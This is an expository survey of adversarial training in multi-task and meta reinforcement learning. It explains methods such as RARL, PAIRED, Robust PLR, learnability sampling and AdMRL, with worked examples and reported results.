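# Adversarial training in multi-task and meta reinforcement learning

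## Training one agent on many tasks against an adversary

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Most of its well-known successes concern a single problem, such as the game of Go. Multi-task and meta reinforcement learning prepare one agent for a family of related problems. Adversarial training adds an adversary, which is any part of the training process designed to lower the agent's performance or expose its weakest cases so that the agent can practise on them. Researchers hope this will produce an agent that copes with its hardest tasks as well as its typical ones. They test the idea mainly in simulation, on robots and small navigation problems.

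### Policies, returns and families of tasks

A task is one decision problem. At each step the agent finds itself in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state; the task's dynamics determine which state comes next. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, in practice a neural network that turns a state into probabilities over actions. Its return is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

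$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return on a single task.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) introduces the field with a family of tasks in which a point on a plane has to reach a goal somewhere on a circle around its starting place. Each goal position is a separate task, and the goal's two coordinates are the task parameters, the numbers that specify a task within its family. According to the survey, an ordinary algorithm may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn to reach one goal from scratch.

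In multi-task reinforcement learning, the agent receives a correct description of the task, here the coordinates of the goal, and has to perform well across the whole set of tasks. In meta reinforcement learning (meta-RL), it receives no description and has to find out from experience which task it faces. Training aims to make it do this quickly. Beck and colleagues regard the multi-task problem as easier, except when the description is an arbitrary label such as "task 7". A multi-task agent cannot guess what an unfamiliar label means, whereas a meta-RL agent can still explore. Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022) use "multi-task" and "meta" as synonyms in *Boosting Exploration in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Networks*, although their agent receives a label for each task.

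Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*, trained agents on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. One policy for all ten tasks reached an average success rate of 82.0 per cent. Three policies of the same design, each trained on one well-chosen group of tasks, reached 94.0 per cent, though three networks also have more capacity than one. An average of 82 per cent could mean that each task succeeds about four times in five, or that eight tasks succeed reliably and two nearly always fail. Adversarial training is meant to prevent the second case.

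### How MAML learns to adapt

Several of the adversarial methods build on MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed to learn the starting parameters of a network, so that a few gradient steps suffice for a new task. Write $J_i(\theta)$ for the expected return on task $i$ of the policy with parameters $\theta$. In the inner loop, the agent plays some episodes of task $i$ with the starting parameters and takes one step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises its return:

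$$\phi_i = \theta + \alpha \nabla J_i(\theta)$$

In the outer loop, it plays the same task again with the adapted parameters $\phi_i$. The algorithm then moves the starting parameters in the direction that raises the return after adaptation, summed over a batch of tasks:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_i J_i(\phi_i)$$

Since $\phi_i$ depends on $\theta$, the outer gradient includes the derivative of the inner update. By the chain rule, task $i$ contributes $(I + \alpha \nabla^2 J_i(\theta))\,\nabla J_i(\phi_i)$. The matrix of second derivatives describes how changing the starting point changes the agent's step from it. Finn and colleagues also tried a version that omits this matrix and needs less computation.

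The outer loop scores the policy only after adaptation, so the starting policy does not have to perform well on any task. In the navigation family, the best starting policy may be one that favours no direction, if one batch of experience is enough to turn it towards the goal. However, each additional inner-loop step requires new episodes, because a policy-gradient estimate is valid only for the policy that generated the data.

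Other methods keep the weights fixed when a new task arrives and infer the task from recent experience. A recurrent agent such as RL² carries a memory of its states, actions and rewards from one episode to the next and uses it to choose actions. PEARL, the algorithm from *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019), uses recent transitions to estimate a probability distribution over a hidden task variable and gives the policy a sample from it.

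### From the average task to the worst one

All these methods ordinarily maximise the average return over a training mix of tasks $p$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{i \sim p}\big[J_i(\theta)\big]$$

In meta-RL, $J_i$ here stands for the return after adaptation. A task that makes up one hundredth of the mix has one hundredth of the weight, and an algorithm can do well by this measure while it neglects that task entirely. Adversarial training replaces the average with a game. Let $\psi$ be whatever the adversary controls and $\Psi$ the set of values open to it. The agent then solves

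$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\psi \in \Psi} \; J(\theta, \psi)$$

Papers that use losses instead of returns swap the two operators, which is why this is usually called a "min-max problem". Nobody can solve it exactly for a neural network, so the common approximation alternates between training the adversary to lower a frozen agent's return and training the agent to withstand a frozen adversary. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points out that the adversary's experience comes from a frozen agent and goes out of date as the agent changes.

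The size of $\Psi$ matters because small disturbances add up over an episode in reinforcement learning. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent with nothing to learn from, while one that is too weak produces little robustness. In Wind, a version of the navigation problem described in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent can move by at most 0.1 along each axis per step, and a hidden wind adds up to 0.08. Against the strongest wind the agent still gains 0.02 per step, so it covers a distance of 1 in 50 steps. If an adversary could raise the wind to 0.12, the agent would drift backwards even at full effort, and no training would bring it to a goal upwind.

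### Where the adversary can act

The adversary can falsify the agent's observations. The point's actual position on the plane does not change, but its sensor gives a wrong reading, and the agent acts on that reading.

An adversary can change the dynamics, for instance by changing the wind. Some adversaries choose a new disturbance at every step, while others set a few physical parameters once per episode. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* observes that setting parameters once per episode often gives more plausible changes because the adversary has fewer values to choose.

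An adversary can corrupt the rewards, so that the agent learns from false feedback about which actions were good. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for adversarial reinforcement learning, lists reward poisoning and manipulation of the environment among the known attacks.

The adversary can choose the task, for example by putting the goal where the agent is least able to reach it. AdMRL, a 2020 method, does this by gradient search over the task parameters. In a milder variant, the adversary changes the task distribution, making some goals more frequent and others rarer.

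Finally, the adversary can interfere with the agent's representation of the task. In Kumar and colleagues' agent, an encoder network turns each task label into a vector, which the policy takes as input. Their adversary shifts this vector and leaves the environment unchanged.

These places overlap. If the tasks in a family differ in their wind, an adversary that chooses the task has the same effect as one that changes the dynamics once per episode. The distinction still matters in practice because each place requires different access to the training process and a different amount of human preparation.

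### What "not hand-designed" can mean

An adversary is hand-designed when a person chooses its attacks, or the places where it may intervene, for the particular environment. Many papers describe their adversary as not hand-designed, but most methods fit that description only in a weak sense, where an algorithm finds the attack within a space that a person defined. For example, a person may have decided that the adversary can push a robot's feet with a force up to some limit, or that tasks differ in the position of a goal on a circle. In the stronger sense, the space of possible attacks is also learned during training.

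In *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2021) present AdMRL, which searches for hard tasks and so doesn't need a list of them. They assume that the formula linking the task parameters to the rewards is known and differentiable, and they concede that without a known family of rewards it is hard even to define the worst case.

Kumar and colleagues come closer to the stronger reading. They claim that their agent learns adversarially "without any manual intervention", in contrast to earlier work that relied on people to create the adversarial examples. Training does produce the vectors that their adversary distorts, but a person still supplies the training tasks and their labels, the form of the vector space, and a weight that sets how much damage to the agent counts relative to the other terms in the adversary's objective. Their method seems to move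 the human choices to a more general level rather than remove them.

### Which task is the hardest?

An adversary that hunts for the agent's weakest task needs a measure of weakness, and different measures pick different tasks. Suppose an agent earns these returns on four tasks:

| Task | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0 |
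| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average return is 7. Worst-case performance, the return on the agent's worst task, is 1. The tail average, also known as CVaR (conditional value at risk), lies between these and is the average over a stated worst fraction of tasks. Over the worst half, tasks C and D, it is 4.5. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) defines the CVaR level so that 1 gives the plain average and 0 gives the single worst task. Other papers number the level differently, so stating the fraction in words is safer.

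Regret is the return that the best policy would get on a task minus the return that the agent gets. By this measure the weakest task is B, even though the agent's return there is the second highest of the four. An adversary that minimises the return would send the agent to D over and over, where no policy can do better than 1 and there is nothing left to learn. Greenberg and colleagues make the same complaint about worst-case objectives with a medical example: for some treatments a fatal outcome is unavoidable, and an algorithm that optimises the minimum may then produce no meaningful result. Their remedy is the tail average. Lin and colleagues chose regret, on the grounds that raw returns can mislead when the best achievable return varies from task to task. Written as a game, their choice becomes

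$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\psi \in \Psi} \; \Big[\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \psi) - J(\theta, \psi)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all policies. PAIRED, a regret game from the same year as AdMRL, applies the idea to generated environments.

Regret is hard to measure because, outside toy problems, nobody knows the best possible return. An algorithm has to estimate it with a second policy trained well on the same task. If that reference policy also scores only 9 on task B, the estimated regret is zero and the adversary passes over the one task on which the agent could improve. Regret also depends on the scale of the rewards. If task A's rewards were ten times as large and the agent scored 96 out of a possible 100, its regret of 4 would exceed that of task B, even though the agent would be within 4 per cent of the best possible return on A. Lin and colleagues mention the ratio of the agent's return to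 the best possible return as an alternative, and by that measure task B, at 75 per cent, is again the weakest.

### Robust against what?

A paper may call an agent "robust" based on any of three different tests. One of these, robustness to attack, measures how well the agent performs while an adversary interferes. A fair test needs a new adversary, because the agent may have learned to counter only the one it trained with. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) freezes the finished agent, trains a new adversary against it, and reports the mean over five random seeds on four simulated control and locomotion tasks. The paper omits soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm without an adversary, from these results on the ground that it has no adversary to test with. But a new adversary could be trained against a frozen soft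 actor-critic agent just as easily, and that comparison would show what adversarial training had added.

An agent is robust to task distribution shift if it still performs well when the mix of tasks in use differs from the mix in training. Lin and colleagues tested PEARL on a simulated four-legged robot that has to run at a given velocity, with training velocities spread evenly between −3 and 3 in each of two directions. PEARL's regret tended to be larger at high velocities. Someone who mostly asked the robot to run fast would therefore see worse performance than the training average suggests, even if every request was within the training range.

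How well an agent generalises to tasks it never saw in training depends partly on how different they are from the training tasks. *METTA* (2026) distinguishes new instances of familiar kinds of task from entirely new families, for which it uses Meta-World's held-out test families. Generalisation also depends on the learner. Beck and colleagues explain that a recurrent agent trained on a narrow mix of tasks may fail outside that mix, whereas MAML's inner loop is an ordinary learning algorithm and can, under certain conditions, keep improving on any task.

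Success in one of these tests is weak evidence of success in the others. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish five things that can change: the initial states, the observations, how the agent's chosen actions are carried out, the dynamics and the rewards. Across published benchmarks and their own small grid-world experiments, the ranking of methods varied with what had changed, and no method always came first. None of the studies they compared tested a change in the observations or in how actions are carried out.

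A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that the mix of training tasks can affect how well an agent adapts, even without an adversary. Their agent starts at the centre of a plane and must end within 0.1 of a goal on a circle of radius 0.9. The reward is the negative distance to the goal, plus a bonus for success. Test goals are drawn uniformly from the circle, and the agent has a few adaptation steps. The researchers varied only the distribution of training goals. With goals spread evenly around the circle, the agent adapted easily to any test goal. With goals on only part of the circle, it overfitted to that part and failed to generalise. With goals all around the circle but heavily concentrated in some regions, it struggled in the sparse ones. Zhang and colleagues report learning curves and descriptions but no success rates, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

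The two failures require different adversaries. If the training goals cover the whole circle unevenly, an adversary could in principle fix the problem by giving more weight to neglected goals. If part of the circle is missing, reweighting cannot help because none of the available goals lie in the gap. The adversary would have to create new tasks, and its success would depend on which tasks it can create.

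## 2017 to 2020: from chosen forces to generated environments

### An adversary that pushes the robot

A policy that works in a simulator can fail on a real robot because the simulator's friction or masses are slightly wrong. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) borrowed from control theory the idea that an error in the physics model acts like an extra force on the robot. For example, a floor with more friction than expected acts like a force on the feet against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands all such forces should also withstand the modelling errors. Nobody can train against every possible force, so their method, RARL, trains a second policy to find the harmful ones.

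Both policies observe the state. The protagonist, the agent that the researchers want to make robust, moves the robot's joints, while the adversary applies a force to the robot's body. The next state depends on both actions. At each step, the protagonist receives reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$. They take turns training, starting with the protagonist, each for a set number of iterations while the other is frozen.

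Because the adversary keeps learning, the protagonist must learn to handle more than one fixed pattern of forces. Ideally, training ends in an equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing on its own. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that this equilibrium can be prohibitively hard to find for neural networks, and proposes making the search easier by rewarding both policies for acting more randomly.

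The adversary learns when and in which direction to push, but a person decides where it may push for each robot. The table gives these choices for five simulated robots, along with the return of the best policy each method found. Pinto and colleagues measured these returns with no adversary present.

| Robot | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
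| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer (a chain of three links) | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (a single leg) | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged walker) | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

In the best of 50 training runs, RARL gained 7 to 8 per cent on two robots and lost about 1 per cent on two others. Pinto and colleagues report that RARL did better on average over the runs on all four of the harder robots. On the Hopper, the best runs were nearly equal, but RARL's results varied much less from run to run, so it seems to have helped there by reducing the number of bad runs.

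They then tested robustness to attack by freezing each finished policy, ordinary or RARL, and training a new adversary against it. The RARL policies did better, but they had already practised against similar adversaries. A harder test changed the robot's mass or the friction of the floor, neither of which had varied in training. The ordinary policies lost much of their return when the friction changed, and the RARL policies lost less. On the Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL also did better for most combinations of changed mass and friction. This is reasonable evidence for the original idea that practice against forces prepares a policy for other errors in the physics.

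An adversary can learn a more effective attack than the obvious one, even when a person has chosen where it pushes. When the cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. To keep the pole upright, the cart had to speed up further and risked running out of bounds. A push the other way would have done less harm because the cart could have slowed down.

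A person also has to limit the adversary's force. Pinto and colleagues relate this limit to the tail average, since a stronger adversary restricts the protagonist's practice to a smaller worst-case fraction of trajectories. With no force, RARL is ordinary training, and with too much, learning becomes unstable. RARL is therefore hand-designed in the strict sense, because a person must choose both the points of contact and the force limit to suit the robot.

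### Inventing tasks without an adversary

RARL makes one task harder, but meta-RL needs a family of tasks, which someone normally has to write. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) automated this work without an adversary. A person supplies an environment with fixed dynamics and no rewards, and the algorithm generates the reward functions that define the tasks.

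It does so with DIAYN, an existing method for discovering skills. DIAYN gives a policy a random code $z$ at the start of each episode. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the states that the policy visits and guesses the code. The policy earns reward when the guess is good, so different codes come to produce recognisably different behaviour. Gupta and colleagues then throw the policy away and keep the discriminator $D$. Each code becomes a task with the reward

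$$r_z(s) = \log D(z \mid s)$$

which is highest in the states that the discriminator associates with that code. MAML trains on these tasks in the usual way. When a person later specifies a real task, the agent adapts to it from the starting parameters that MAML has found.

The experiments used a point moving on a plane, HalfCheetah running at various target speeds, and a four-legged robot that has to reach goal positions. In all three, the agent learned new tasks faster than one that started from scratch. It nearly matched MAML trained on hand-written tasks on the plane and HalfCheetah, but did worse than MAML on the four-legged robot. Surprisingly, a discriminator with random weights also produced useful tasks on the plane and for the four-legged robot. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practising adaptation in the right environment, whatever the tasks.

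### The minimax claim and its assumptions

Gupta and colleagues also claim that tasks built in this way are minimax optimal, meaning that an agent that meta-learns on them has the lowest possible regret on the worst distribution of test tasks. The argument begins with tasks that reward the agent only if the episode ends at a goal state, which the agent does not know in advance. The agent explores with some policy $\pi$ until an episode ends at the goal, then returns there in every later episode. If $\rho(g)$ is the probability that an exploratory episode ends at goal $g$, the search takes $1/\rho(g)$ episodes on average.

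Suppose there are four possible goals, one of which is correct. An agent that ends each episode at a goal chosen with equal probability needs four episodes on average to find the correct one, whichever it is. An agent that ends at one goal with probability 0.7 and at each of the others with probability 0.1 needs an average of 1.4 episodes if the goal it visits most is correct, but ten if another one is. When nothing is known about the test tasks, exploring all goals equally therefore minimizes the worst-case average, and meta-learning on evenly distributed goals produces this behaviour.

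Mutual information provides a way to obtain such goals. The mutual information between the code $z$ and the final state $s_T$ is

$$I(s_T; z) = H(s_T) - H(s_T \mid z)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread. The first term is largest when the final states cover the environment evenly. The second is smallest when each code always leads to the same final state. A skill-discovery method that maximises the difference therefore turns random codes into evenly distributed goals.

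The proof rests on strong assumptions. The dynamics must be deterministic and the same in every task, so the result does not cover changes in friction or wind. The reward must come only at the last step. The skill-discovery method must reach the maximum, with final states spread evenly over the whole environment. The learner also must not remember anything about its failed attempts before it first finds the goal. MAML meets this condition because a reward of zero gives a gradient of zero. A learner with a memory could rule out the goals it had already tried, so with four goals it would need 2.5 episodes on average instead of four.

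Gupta and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary rewards using tasks that reward only one exact trajectory, but they acknowledge that the resulting bound is generally loose. The practical algorithm also differs from the theory because DIAYN uses states from the whole episode, not just the final state. They report experimental results averaged over 20 evaluation tasks, which show faster adaptation to a typical task but do not test the claim about the worst one.

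DIAYN finishes its work before meta-learning begins, so the tasks cannot change as the agent improves. Jabri, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, removed this restriction and moved to agents that see only camera images. Their algorithm, CARML, sorts the agent's past trajectories into groups of similar ones and turns each group into a task. The agent practises these tasks with RL², the recurrent method that carries its memory across episodes. Its new trajectories go into the next round of sorting. The reward for task $z$ is

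$$r_z(s) = \lambda \log q(s \mid z) - \log q(s)$$

where $q$ is the model that does the sorting. The first term favours states typical of the task, and the second favours states that are rare in the agent's experience overall. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

In a simulated room with five objects, the agent had four episodes to work out which object to approach. It succeeded 71 per cent of the time in a room it had trained in and 59 per cent when the objects and their positions changed. Agents without this prior training needed over a hundred times as much experience to do as well on a single task. Transfer was weaker for a robot arm that had to push an object to a goal.

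CARML does not tie the tasks it invents to those a person will later want. In the room, the agent sometimes stopped just short of the right object and collected the reward for being near it. Jabri and colleagues add that the method has no built-in way to tell when to stop training, because its objective may not track performance on real tasks. This way of inventing tasks also does not specifically favor those the agent handles badly.

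### PAIRED: a generator, a protagonist and an antagonist

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used an adversary to design the environment. In unsupervised environment design, a person provides an environment with some free parameters, such as the positions of the walls, start and goal in a maze, and an algorithm chooses their values for training.

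The simplest choice is domain randomisation, which draws the values at random. Random walls rarely form anything like a corridor, so the agent gets little practice with real mazes. The minimax alternative trains a generator to lower the agent's return, as RARL trains its adversary, and such a generator can simply wall off the goal. PAIRED avoids both problems by training a generator to maximise the agent's regret. A second agent, the antagonist, serves as the reference for estimating it. One round of training goes as follows:

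1. The generator chooses the parameters and so builds a maze.
2. The protagonist, the agent that the researchers will eventually use, plays several episodes in it.
3. The antagonist plays several episodes in the same maze.
4. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
5. The generator and the antagonist each receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three then update their policies.

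Dennis and colleagues also tried giving the two agents the ordinary maze reward while the generator still received the regret. With this change, the agents learned to solve more complex mazes, probably because regret is a noisy signal that depends on how the other agent happened to play. The transfer results below come from agents that received regret.

The maze reward shows what difference regret makes. An agent that reaches the goal at step $M$ of an episode with at most $T$ steps receives $1 - 0.9\,M/T$, and an agent that never arrives receives 0. Take $T = 250$, leave discounting aside, and suppose the generator can build four mazes:

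| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Reward for a minimax generator | Reward for PAIRED's generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room; both agents arrive at step 10 | 0.964 | 0.964 | −0.964 | 0 |
| Medium maze; antagonist arrives at step 50, protagonist at step 100 in half its attempts | 0.82 | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0.50 |
| Long maze; antagonist arrives at step 150, protagonist never | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |

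A minimax generator gets its maximum reward of 0 from either the walled-off goal or the long maze. If the protagonist solves the long maze even occasionally, only the walled-off goal still gives that reward, so the generator has no incentive to build anything else and the protagonist learns nothing. PAIRED's generator gets no reward for an impossible maze and the highest reward for the medium one.

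The step penalty also steers the generator away from needlessly hard mazes. If the protagonist never solved the medium maze either, the regret there would be 0.82, compared with 0.46 for the long maze. The maze with the highest regret is then the easiest one that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. As the protagonist masters the easy mazes, the generator has to build harder ones.

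Regret leads to different choices of policy as well as different mazes. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five environments. One policy succeeds in all of them, scoring 75 each time. Five other policies each score 100 in four environments and fail with 0 in the fifth, which is different for each policy. Training for the best average selects one of these five, because they average 80 and the steady policy averages 75. Minimising the largest regret selects the steady policy, because it is never more than 25 below the best possible score, while each of the others is 100 below it in one environment. In another example, one policy always scores 0 and another scores 100 in one environment and −1 in a hopeless one. A pure worst-case rule prefers the first policy because its lowest score is one point higher.

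Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and the antagonist jointly respond as well as possible to the protagonist. The proof treats the generator and antagonist as a single player, which leaves an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. They also prove a weaker result: if the two do not coordinate, the protagonist at equilibrium does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. Otherwise, it could improve by copying the antagonist. Neither theorem guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium.

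### How well PAIRED agents transfer

In the experiments, the generator placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. The protagonist saw only the five-by-five patch around it. After training, Dennis and colleagues tested it without further learning on mazes that it had never seen, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. All methods coped well with most of the simple layouts. On the two hardest, which a person had designed, the success rates were as follows:

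| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The advantage is clear, although 18 per cent is only nine successes in 50 attempts. The generator never received a description of a maze, but the solvable paths in its mazes grew longer during training. Under the other two methods, the solved paths stayed short.

A second experiment used a Hopper, as in RARL. The adversary could add torque to the joints, up to a limit that rose from one tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 iterations. At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the robot's return to zero, and it stayed there. PAIRED's adversary had to leave the antagonist able to earn some return, so the task stayed solvable, and its agents performed better when mass and friction changed. The comparison shows that PAIRED depends less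 on a well-chosen limit, but not that it would beat RARL with a limit tuned to the robot, because Dennis and colleagues deliberately let the minimax adversary become too strong.

PAIRED reduces the work of designing tasks, but a person still chooses which parameters are free and how the generator sets them. The second choice turned out to be important. When the generator filled the grid square by square, its agents solved mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the design that the researchers adopted. They suspect that an untrained generator of the square-by-square kind builds mostly impossible mazes, where both agents score 0 and the generator has nothing to learn from. The training mazes were generated automatically, but the researchers tuned the settings for the transfer tests on a separate set of human-made layouts, including another maze and another labyrinth,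 which therefore helped to select the agents.

### Unstable generators and their repair

Training the generator is itself a hard reinforcement learning problem. The generator must build a whole maze before it receives any reward, and that reward depends on two agents that are both changing. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, identified two ways PAIRED fails. In the first, the generator stops exploring early and settles on a narrow range of designs. In one set of maze experiments, its mazes became emptier during training, and the agents transferred poorly to the test mazes.

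In the second, the protagonist falls behind and never recovers. This happened in a car-racing simulator where the generator draws the track. The early tracks exploited the protagonist's weaknesses, while the antagonist learned to drive. Soon even simple tracks gave a large regret, so the generator had no incentive to build better ones. After five million steps, the protagonist still could not drive round tracks that were easy for the antagonist, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks. At an equilibrium, the protagonist would have copied the antagonist's policy, but in practice gradient updates did not find that policy.

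One of the repairs makes the protagonist do this copying. It adds a term to the protagonist's loss that pulls its action probabilities towards the antagonist's, a technique known as behavioural cloning. Another adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the generator and both agents for keeping their choices varied. Mediratta and colleagues compared these repairs on 12 test mazes after training with 25 blocks. They included Robust PLR, a rival method that learns no generator: it draws random levels, scores them by estimated regret, and trains the agent only on the high-scoring ones. ("Level" is the usual word in this literature for one setting of the environment's parameters.)

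| Method | Average share of attempts solved |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with cloning | 18% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

The repairs more than doubled PAIRED's success rate, but it still only matched a method that picks from random mazes. Cloning alone did not help in these mazes. On the racing tracks, the best version combined the entropy bonus with having each agent clone the other, and it clearly beat Robust PLR. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus worked best on its own. Anyone applying PAIRED to a new environment therefore has to find out which repair it needs.

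### Do regret estimates measure regret?

Robust PLR and its successor ACCEL, which also makes random changes to high-scoring levels, have no antagonist. They estimate regret from the agent's own value network, which predicts the return from the current observation. One common estimate, MaxMC, averages the gap between the highest return so far on the level and the predicted value $V(o_t)$ over the $T$ steps of an episode:

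$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\big)$$

Another, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which events turn out better than the value network predicted.

Both depend on the quality of the predictions. Suppose an agent always solves a level with the best possible return, 0.9, but cannot see the goal for most of the episode, and its value network predicts 0.5. MaxMC is then 0.4, although the regret is zero. On a solvable level where the agent has never succeeded, the highest return so far is 0, so MaxMC cannot be positive unless the network predicts a negative return, even though the true regret may be close to 1.

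*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested how these scores behave in practice. It used a trained agent in JaxNav, a simulated robot-navigation environment built for the study, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC was unrelated to whether a level was at the edge of the agent's ability and rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss did a little better, but was so noisy that many levels the agent had already mastered still received high scores. In effect, the methods spent much of their training on levels from which the agent could learn little. The evidence comes from one trained agent in one environment, and the correlation with success was weak, so it is safer to conclude that the scores are poor guides to regret than that they reliably favour easy levels.

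As a replacement, Rutherford and colleagues propose learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is

$$p\,(1-p)$$

Learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a level. It is 0 for levels that the agent always or never solves, and peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$. One can read $p$ as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and $1-p$ as the room for improvement. By default, Sampling for Learnability runs the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains the agent on an equal mix of these and new random levels, and repeats the selection after 50 updates.

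The evaluation of Sampling for Learnability used 10,000 random solvable levels instead of a few hand-designed mazes. Each agent ran on all of them, then ran again on the fraction where it did worst, because some low scores in the first run are only bad luck. In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar average success over the full set, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst levels. It also had the strongest worst-case results on Minigrid mazes and on XLand-Minigrid, a benchmark for meta-RL.

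Regret can still work as a training signal if someone can tell which levels are solvable. Rutherford and colleagues tested a version of their method that scored each level by $1-p$ and drew only from levels known to be solvable. On such levels the best possible success rate is 1, so this score is very close to true regret, and the version performed as well as learnability. When they allowed unsolvable levels, the same score performed badly because impossible levels scored highest.

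Sampling for Learnability gives a level that the agent never solves a score of 0, whether the level is impossible or merely too hard. The method therefore ignores some of the agent's worst failures until the agent solves those levels by chance. It also needs tasks with a clear success or failure, a simulator fast enough to run thousands of extra episodes, and a random generator that produces valid levels reasonably often.

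Rutherford and colleagues' analysis covers the scores that Robust PLR and ACCEL use, and PAIRED's comparison of two agents is a different estimate. In one special case it coincides with learnability. Suppose both agents solve a maze with the same probability $p$, success is worth 1, and the antagonist gets two attempts. Its best return is then 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^2$, and the protagonist's average return is $p$, so the expected estimate is

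$$1-(1-p)^2 - p = p\,(1-p)$$

The true regret could be anything up to $1-p$, depending on what a better policy would achieve. When the two agents differ in ability, the estimate also includes the gap between them, which caused the failure on the racing tracks. Mediratta and colleagues tested the estimate more directly by replacing PAIRED's generator with ACCEL's random editing and keeping the two-agent score. On three validation mazes, this combination did much worse than ACCEL with positive value loss. Using an antagonist therefore does not guarantee a better estimate, even compared with a score as noisy as positive value loss.

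## 2020: searching for the task the agent adapts to worst

PAIRED's generator finds hard mazes by trial and error. When a few numbers specify the task and a formula gives its rewards, an algorithm can search more directly. It calculates which small change to those numbers would raise the agent's regret most, then makes that change. AdMRL uses this method for agents that adapt to each new task.

### MAML's sensitivity to its training tasks

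AdMRL followed evidence that meta-RL depends heavily on the choice of training tasks. In *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020) trained MAML to move a point on a plane towards a goal. They drew the goals uniformly from a square and varied only its size. All five training runs converged with the usual square, where each coordinate lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Three converged with a limit of 0.3, two with a limit of 1, and one with a limit of 2. They then tested each agent, after a single gradient step, on goals with coordinates between −2 and 2. MAML failed to generalise to these goals even when trained on the largest square, which covers all of them. The other settings came from the original MAML experiments with the usual square, so poor tuning may explain part of the failure.

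Chance also seems to play a large part. In another experiment, a simulated humanoid had to run in a given direction. Agents that trained on directions between 0 and 180 degrees averaged 221 when tested at 30 degrees. In the mirror image of this test, agents trained on directions between 180 and 360 degrees and averaged 81 when tested at 330. Over enough runs, the two averages should be about equal.

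Mehta and colleagues' remedy, Meta-ADR, learns which tasks to train on. Several small policies, called particles, propose tasks within a hand-set range. MAML collects episodes on each task before and after its gradient step, and a discriminator network learns to tell the two sets apart. A particle earns more reward when the discriminator recognises the episodes from after the step. The particles' training rule also pushes them apart, which keeps their proposals varied. The method needs no episodes beyond MAML's own and does not use the task's reward function.

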